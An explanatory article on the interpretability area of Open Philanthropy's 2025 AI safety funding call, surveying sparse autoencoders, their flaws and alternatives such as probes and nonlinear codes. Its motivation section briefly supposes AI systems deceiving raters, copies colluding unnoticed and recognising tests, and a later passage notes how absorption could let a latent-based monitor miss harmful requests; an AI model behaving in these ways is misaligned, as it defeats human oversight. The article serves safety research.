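# Finding feature representations: the interpretability research area in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals

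## What did Open Philanthropy ask researchers to find?

"Finding feature representations" is a section of a call for research proposals that Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published in February 2025. The section belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and does all its computation on those lists. The numbers encode the variables that matter, such as whether the text is in French or whether a line of code contains a bug, but they aren't labelled, so researchers have to work out where and in what form each variable is encoded. Open Philanthropy offered to fund better methods for doing this, above all alternatives to the sparse autoencoder, which was then the most widely studied tool for the job.

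Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro wrote the call for Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The main document, *Request for Proposals* (2025), gave a planned budget of roughly $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical AI safety, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April 2025. The launch announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding. Open Philanthropy's 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* had already included interpretability as one of four directions, with up to $1 million per proposal.

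The 21 areas fell into five groups, and finding feature representations was one of seven areas under "Model transparency". Open Philanthropy starred eight areas that it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar. Finding feature representations had neither mark. The only starred area in its group was "Applications of white-box techniques", which means making practical use of knowledge about a model's internals. So the funder was more eager to support uses of existing interpretability tools than the invention of replacements, though it wanted both.

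### Features, directions and superposition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or part of a word. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this research, the list has 512 entries. You can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

A feature is a variable that the network represents and computes with, but the field has no agreed formal definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would then have the same standing as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because a protein-folding model may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. The paper tentatively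 adopts the third, which counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admits that this is slightly circular. Researchers responding to the request therefore can't check a candidate feature against an agreed definition and have to rely on indirect evidence.

Most of the work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the length along that direction gives the feature's strength. If three features have values x₁, x₂ and x₃ and directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, and each further feature adds another term. The feature values may depend on the text in very complicated ways, but the step from those values to the activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected this partly because of known examples and partly because neural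 networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If every direction had to be at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 dimensions could hold only 512 features. It can hold far more when the directions only have to be *nearly* perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look faintly active too. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

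Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models. But it would explain the familiar problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If superposition is common, researchers can't go through the neurons one by one and write down what each represents, because the features lie along other directions, and there are more of them than the layer has dimensions.

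### The methods on the list

The request is in the call's companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), and begins with the methods researchers already had. These are either supervised methods, which need labelled examples, or unsupervised methods, which work from the network alone or from unlabelled data.

The supervised methods are probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. To look for a "French" feature, a researcher collects texts labelled as French or not French, records the model's activations at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it looks for a single direction. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also detect properties that the model represents in a more complex way than as a single direction.

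Probes take little compute to train, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a good score establishes only that the model's activations correlate with a property. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so the probe may detect a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment, run with Ravichander and Hovy, in which every training example shared the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. A limit that matters more for discovery is that the researcher has to name the property beforehand, so probes can't find a variable that nobody thought to look for.

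Singular value decomposition is the oldest of the unsupervised methods. It splits a weight matrix (the table of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input) into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix maps one to the other. Open Philanthropy cites Millidge and Black for this method. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) summarises their observation that the directions often make sense to humans in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations as a sum of parts that contain no negative numbers, so the parts cannot cancel each other out. The request's example is McGrath and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activations of the game-playing program AlphaZero, then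 broke those activations into factors to see what else they contained.

Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much a small change at one layer changes the next. Their method, in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), discards directions with no effect on the output and rotates the rest so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible. On small networks trained for modular addition and image classification, it isolated features used in the computation. It did not work well on two small language models, where the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique.

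Singular value decomposition and the gradient-based method return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. That is too few under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using larger dictionaries.

### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning removes the ceiling. The aim is to find a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation is nearly a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this by passing activations through a very wide layer in which few units are active. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained at the AI company Anthropic, the first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each unit i of the wide layer from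 the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each unit a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, with another learned constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

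‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing every direction's length at one. They also used the same vectors for the encoder and decoder, because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it.

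A small example shows what the penalty is for. Shi and colleagues consider a layer with two dimensions and three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose the activation is (2, 0). The strengths (2, 0, 0) reconstruct it exactly, since 2d₁ = (2, 0). So do the strengths (3, 1, 1), since 3d₁ = (3, 0) and d₂ + d₃ = (−1, 0). Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to every strength never changes the result, so there are infinitely many exact answers. They all have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The absolute values sum to 2 for (2, 0, 0) and 5 for (3, 1, 1), so the losses are 2λ and 5λ, and the first is lower. A simple encoder can produce the strengths (2, 0, 0). If its weights equal the three directions and its constants are zero, it computes 2, −1 and −1, and the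 ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0.

The choice depends on an assumption about the network, though. If the network had set its three features to 3, 1 and 1, the activation would still be (2, 0), and the autoencoder would still output 2, 0 and 0. If all three features had the value 1, the activation would be zero, and no method that uses only this layer could distinguish that input from one with no features. The penalty also lowers the strengths slightly. For a code of the form (a, 0, 0), the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 1.9 instead of 2. Later designs changed the sparsity rule partly to remove this shrinkage.

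In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee recovering the structure researchers are looking for. Shi and colleagues call the units of the wide layer "latents" because researchers still have to establish whether each one matches a feature of the model.

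Latents often look like features. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from samples of text that activated it, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, these predictions were far better for latents than for individual neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the final one. One latent from a larger Pythia model was active on apostrophes, and removing it from the activation mainly made the model less likely to continue with an "s". The next year, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or part of one). A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded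 to pictures of it, though the SAE had been trained only on text.

### The terms of the request

Open Philanthropy called sparse dictionary learning "a significant breakthrough" but listed several faults, including persistent reconstruction errors and latents that miss the simplest, "atomic" features. Its one eligibility rule was that applicants had to make clear which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning their project would tackle.

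That requirement is light compared with others in the call. Applicants under "Applications of white-box techniques" had to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives that don't use a model's internals. Those under "Activation monitoring", which covers probes that detect bad behaviour as it happens, had to beat strong baselines or at least compare their methods with them. Proposals for new ways to find features didn't have to promise such comparisons. The request reads as one for basic research, where a well-chosen problem matters more than an immediately useful result.

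The remaining criteria were preferences. Open Philanthropy did not want many applicants making small changes to existing techniques for small gains on established metrics. Thoughtful modifications of SAEs could qualify, but a larger departure had a better chance if the applicant could justify it well. The suggested projects were also larger departures. They covered features that do not lie along directions, features that are not sparse, and splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. Open Philanthropy wanted new techniques tested on SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, where that made sense. It also wanted anyone using probes, especially nonlinear ones, to check that the feature came from the network rather than the probe.

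In line with this last preference, Open Philanthropy excluded only probes that detect something the model itself does not represent. For example, a powerful probe may be able to detect from the activations that a user is jailbreaking a model (tricking it into breaking its developer's rules) even if the model has no representation of being jailbroken. Such a probe could be a valuable alarm, but the aim here was to understand the computation inside the network. Open Philanthropy suggested that such probes might fit the areas on applications or on probes. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a probe that has found one of the model's variables can have the same accuracy as one that combines scattered correlates, as Belinkov pointed out.

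### Why a safety funder wanted this

Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for the whole call. The nearer-term one concerns AI agents at about human level. The organisation thought it prudent to prepare for AI that could automate most of knowledge workers' tasks within a few years, and it worried that such systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications. Research could help by measuring worst-case behaviour, producing misaligned models in the laboratory to study them, and developing a more rigorous science of AI cognition, which might lead to better methods of shaping and monitoring models.

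The other motivation concerns AI systems more capable than humans. Open Philanthropy believes most current safety techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing it. Training on human ratings fails if the system can deceive the raters. Schemes for containing an untrusted AI fail if copies of it can collude unnoticed, or if it can tell a test from a real opportunity to do harm. To trust an AI that can outsmart them, people would need a way to predict how it will act in new settings, or at least whether its actions there will be safe enough.

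A system that recognises tests can pass them all, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in the cases that matter. What it computes would be better evidence. Describing a computation requires identifying its variables, and a network's variables, called features, are not visible in its activations. Open Philanthropy therefore held that almost all attempts to understand model internals involve finding features. The call also included a group of areas, "Trust from first principles", that sought to predict behaviour without understanding a particular model in all its details.

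The two motivations require different things of a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish success at a practical task from faithfulness, which means that an explanation identifies computations the original model really uses. In a case they cite from Makelov and colleagues, editing activations along a certain direction changed the model's answer as intended, but did so by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. That direction might be enough for someone who only wants to steer or monitor today's agents, provided it kept working. But it would mislead someone trying to predict what a more capable system will do in an untested situation, because the model doesn't normally arrive at its answers that way.

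## What did the request say was wrong with sparse autoencoders?

Open Philanthropy said that sparse autoencoders have persistent reconstruction errors and latents that aren't atomic. It added that the directions may have a complicated geometry, and that it is unclear how many latents are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept.

### Where the directions point

The complaint about geometry came partly from Jake Mendel, one of the request's authors, who made it while working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He joined Open Philanthropy in November 2024, according to its staff page *Jake Mendel*.

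Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, imagined explaining a layer to someone who then has to build a working copy of it. The explanation lists the features, describes when each is active, and says that their directions are random apart from being nearly perpendicular. Mendel argued that the copy would fail even if the descriptions were perfect and the reconstruction exact, because the network also depends on the specific direction of each feature. Adding the SAE's table of directions would fix the copy, but Mendel didn't count the table as an explanation because nobody understands what it contains.

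Feature directions are arranged in ways that superposition alone doesn't explain. Directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and maps of SAE directions place related concepts close together. If superposition were the full explanation, directions would overlap only because the layer has too few dimensions for all its features, and it wouldn't matter which features overlapped. A defender could reply that superposition allows for correlations between features and that the circle is one such pattern. A commenter on the post answered that this concedes the point, because the correlations between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement except for a rotation, and so contain everything that needed explaining.

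It is less clear how common such structure is. One of the researchers who found the circles said the team had sorted SAE directions into clusters and inspected plots of them. Of about 2,000 clusters from the language model Mistral-7B, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting, though the method might have missed other shapes. By contrast, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls curved structure abundant and suggests that a single latent captures only part of it.

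Mendel's argument would apply even to an SAE with no other faults, so lowering reconstruction error wouldn't resolve it. The argument doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, but Mendel thought it quite likely that a better theory would replace superposition instead of adding to it. A good representation puts similar meanings together, so sentences about blue boats sit near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An SAE might find those clusters without finding the variables that the network computes with.

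### The part that SAEs leave out

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the damage in GPT-4 by replacing the activations at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A more common metric compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. The high score means little, because zeroing a layer does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

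Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error falls as SAEs grow. For an SAE on GPT-4 with n latents, of which k are active at a time, the error as a share of the activations' variance is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as latents are added, but the second doesn't contain n, so adding latents can't reduce it. With 128 active latents and 16 million in total, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 0.18, so more than three quarters of the error would remain however many latents were added. This floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise.

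The part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct also makes the model's behaviour harder to explain. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced how latents at different layers combine to produce a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Its diagrams include the SAE errors as nodes alongside the latents. When *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) applied this method to a classifier, some of the nodes that affected the answer were errors, which show where something relevant happens but not what it is.

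Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The best linear formula for predicting an SAE's error from the original activation explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This predictable part shrank in wider SAEs, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn. When SAEs were widened with the same number of active latents, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers.

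Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part probably isn't just noise, because adding it back to the original SAE's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The simple encoder isn't the main cause, because a slower, more thorough search for the best latent strengths barely reduced the unpredictable part.

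Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important. Later work weakened this criticism. As Engels and colleagues recount, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another. The errors still harm predictions, but apparently no more than other realistic changes of the same size.

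### How much does an interpretable latent prove?

The request supported its doubts about monosemanticity by citing the same Anthropic work that had produced the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it. They chose the four latents they examined most closely because these had straightforward interpretations, and they warned that the four weren't representative. About 65% of the latents in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They also wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether latents faithfully capture the computations of the model they were studying.

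Ratings of this kind test whether the concept is present when the latent is active, so they can't detect a latent that stays inactive when the concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent. In an SAE with a million latents, they found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges found most of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals. The true failure rate could be higher than 6%, because the test excluded rare latents and those that stopped activating when their examples were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

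In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) found that adding irrelevant context to a request, or reformatting it, changed which latents responded. In all 27 SAEs they tested, these changes had a stronger effect than small edits to wording or punctuation.

Two results from 2025 raised deeper doubts about SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAEs produce interpretable-looking latents even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an overview of the research area, lists both results among the main critiques. The random-network result may occur simply because text is full of patterns, some of which survive a pass through random weights. In that case, an interpretable latent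 may describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores show if an SAE has found real features. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

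They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping one component of each SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs also scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out labelled concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

The restricted SAEs are only partly random. In one version, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It can still turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the other versions, either the encoder or the decoder still learns freely. The experiment therefore shows that high scores can't establish that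 ordinary SAEs have found the right directions, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing.

### When should separate runs agree?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two training runs must produce nearly the same result, apart from the order and sign of the latents. It also proves that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while using different latents for the same input, so agreement on the directions doesn't guarantee the same result.

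Their main condition concerns the latents that are active on any two inputs, taken together. Let D be the table of directions and z any list of strengths for those latents. The condition is that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two lists of strengths, z and z′, give the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) is zero. The left-hand inequality implies that z − z′ must then also be zero, so the two lists are the same. The three directions at 120 degrees discussed earlier violate the condition when all three are involved, because they sum to zero.

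Older theory required the condition to hold for every possible combination of latents, which is impossible to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Their result also requires good reconstruction and combinations varied enough that no two latents always appear together. Their modified SAE, which allows negative strengths among other changes, was more stable and had lower error than a standard TopK SAE. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, because two runs can agree on the same wrong answer.

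How an SAE is trained also affects what its latents do. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that respond to a single word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing such a latent made the model less likely to produce that word, so these latents connect to something the model uses. But on the same base model, the effect depended on the SAE family. In one family, the word nearly always returned close to its original rank among the model's predictions.

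### Splitting and absorption

The request's last complaint was that latents aren't atomic. In feature splitting, a latent from a small SAE breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on. Latents can also be too complex. Bussmann, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one and found that many of these directions were sums of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". So we can't conclude that a latent is a basic unit because it is interpretable or because it comes from an SAE of a particular size.

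Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" as a unit vector p, and the word "short" adds a unit vector c at right angles to p. The activation is then p on most S-words and p + c on "short". An SAE could have one latent for p and another for c. On "short", each would have a strength of 1, so the sparsity penalty would be 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight.

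Alternatively, the SAE could replace the latent for c with a merged latent in the direction (p + c)/√2. If the latent for p is inactive on "short", the merged latent reconstructs the activation exactly with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The penalty on other S-words is 1 either way. Training therefore favours the merged latent, and a simple encoder can produce the right strengths. For the p latent, encoder weights of p − c give 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short", while for the merged latent, weights of √2c give 0 and √2.

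The resulting latent appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". Anyone who looks only at the text where it is active will miss this gap. Similarly, if a narrower latent covered one kind of harmful request, a general latent for harmful requests could fail to activate on that kind, and a monitor based on the general latent would then miss it.

Dorrell proved a general version of this result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. A separate latent for c would break that rule, because "short" always starts with S. The rule comes from the training objective, so splitting and absorption aren't evidence that the network lacks general features. Dorrell also showed that as a dictionary gets wider, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own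 latent.

The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). They assume that atomic features exist and prove that, with the right sparsity, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. In some hierarchies, a general latent disappeared as the SAE grew and then came back at larger sizes.

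Peng and colleagues may disagree with Dorrell because their objectives differ. Dorrell's penalty increases with all activity, so merging two latents always reduces it. Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active latents, and an extra one within that limit adds no penalty. Their findings also fit the artificial-data test, in which SAEs found common features and missed rare ones. That pattern is less reassuring for safety, where the features of interest may be rare. It is also unclear whether the result carries over from embedding models to the inner layers of a model that writes text.

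### The repairs

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that small improvements might solve these problems, and named several. None of these improvements addresses Mendel's complaint about geometry, because they all still produce a list of directions.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. JumpReLU leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Neither rule rewards making a strength smaller, so both remove the main cause of shrinkage. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than the original design at the same sparsity, and that the gap widened with scale. With two further changes to training, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were permanently inactive.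 But Engels and colleagues found the persistent error in both kinds of SAE. Counting latents may also encourage absorption. In the "short" example, merging halves the number of active latents but cuts the original penalty by only 29%.

Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training to reduce the errors that affect the model's behaviour. It trains the SAE to preserve the model's output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, instead of only matching the activation itself. They found that this preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents. End-to-end training still rewards sparsity, so the incentive to merge latents remains.

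Matryoshka SAEs, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", keeping the general latent active on "short" reduces that dictionary's squared error from 2 to 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.59λ. So the general latent stays active unless λ is above about 1.7. But the design doesn't guarantee that the SAE finds the right features. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with rare and common features, it recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common, and it recovered no more in total than BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

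Transcoders and crosscoders change what the sparse layer has to reproduce. A transcoder, introduced by Dunefsky and colleagues, predicts the output of one of the model's components from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a stored state. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose concluded in 2025 that transcoders beat SAEs for interpretability. A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues, reads from and reconstructs several layers or several models at once. It is meant for features spread over many layers, which an SAE trained on one layer captures only in part. However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty creates artefacts when researchers use a crosscoder to compare a model before and after chat training.

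## What alternatives did it propose, and how have they fared?

The repairs all assume that a feature is a single direction, that few features are active at once, and that activations are the right thing to decompose. Open Philanthropy suggested projects that would drop each of these assumptions.

### Features that fill a plane

A feature with one coordinate can lie along a direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. A feature with several coordinates can fill a plane or a larger linear subspace, and a linear probe can still read off each coordinate. In a truly nonlinear code, no weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the feature. Open Philanthropy used "nonlinear" for both planes and truly nonlinear codes. It called the evidence for nonlinear representations weak for language models and strong for other architectures.

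Part of the evidence from language models came from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. In GPT-2, they clustered SAE latents and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each with its items in order.

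An SAE tends to split such a circle into separate latents. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can reconstruct every day exactly, with an average sparsity penalty of about 1.27λ. Seven latents, one for each day, are also exact, but their penalty is only λ because each day needs just one latent, with a strength of 1. Training therefore favours seven latents for one two-dimensional feature, and their separate descriptions don't show that they form a circle.

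Whether that is a mistake depends on what the model does with the circle. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, changing only the position on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from another problem. So the circle carries information about which day the problem mentions, but this doesn't establish that the model adds days by moving around it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right.

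*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition differently. The model answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When the relevant part of the activation from this question was copied into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14 (or, oddly, 114). The same 28 neurons in one layer help with sums of months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Circles appear in this computation, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as suits decimal numbers, rather than every 7 or 12. The result supports multi-dimensional features but undermines the obvious assumption that the model uses the calendar circles to add weekdays and months.

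Engels and colleagues had seen that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the model represents time continuously between days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

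Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. If so, seven latents are a better description than they seemed in 2024, though they still don't explain the arrangement. Weekdays may be a special case, since there are only seven of them. The experiments also didn't cover quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did look at such quantities. (A manifold is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface.) They found curved arrangements for temperature, age and colour in Llama-3.1-8B, and trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. The SAEs used many partly redundant latents, each active on a stretch of the curve, although in principle a few latents could span the subspace that contains the curve and be active together all along it. When the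 concept was a calendar year, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. This might also explain why separately trained SAEs learn different latents, because there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces.

### Othello and truly nonlinear codes

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs and flip each other's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without being given the board. Nonlinear probes could recover the board from the network's activations but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

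In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black, white or empty. Linear probes had never scored above 75% on the colour labels, while nonlinear probes had reached 98.7%. On the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies.

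The wrong labels can make a linear code look nonlinear. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when the product mt is 1. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if m and t each have their own direction. A nonlinear probe can, because it can multiply m and t.

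Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors relative to the edited board, compared with 0.12 for edits based on nonlinear probes and 2.72 with no edit. However, the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does, since late in the game the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable.

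Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to apply the same approach in other settings by choosing a simple environment in which some features are known, training a transformer in it, and measuring how linearly it represents those features. It also wanted them to look for features that SAEs miss because of nonlinearity, in cases where relabelling the features, as with "mine" and "yours", could not explain the result.

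The clearest exception so far comes from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat sequences. The smallest networks stored the item at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in onion-like layers. Any direction cuts through several layers, so no linear subspace isolates one position. Larger networks gave each position its own linear subspace, so the smallest ones may use the onion code because they lack space. The circles and curves in large language models aren't codes of this kind, because they lie in linear subspaces of a few dimensions.

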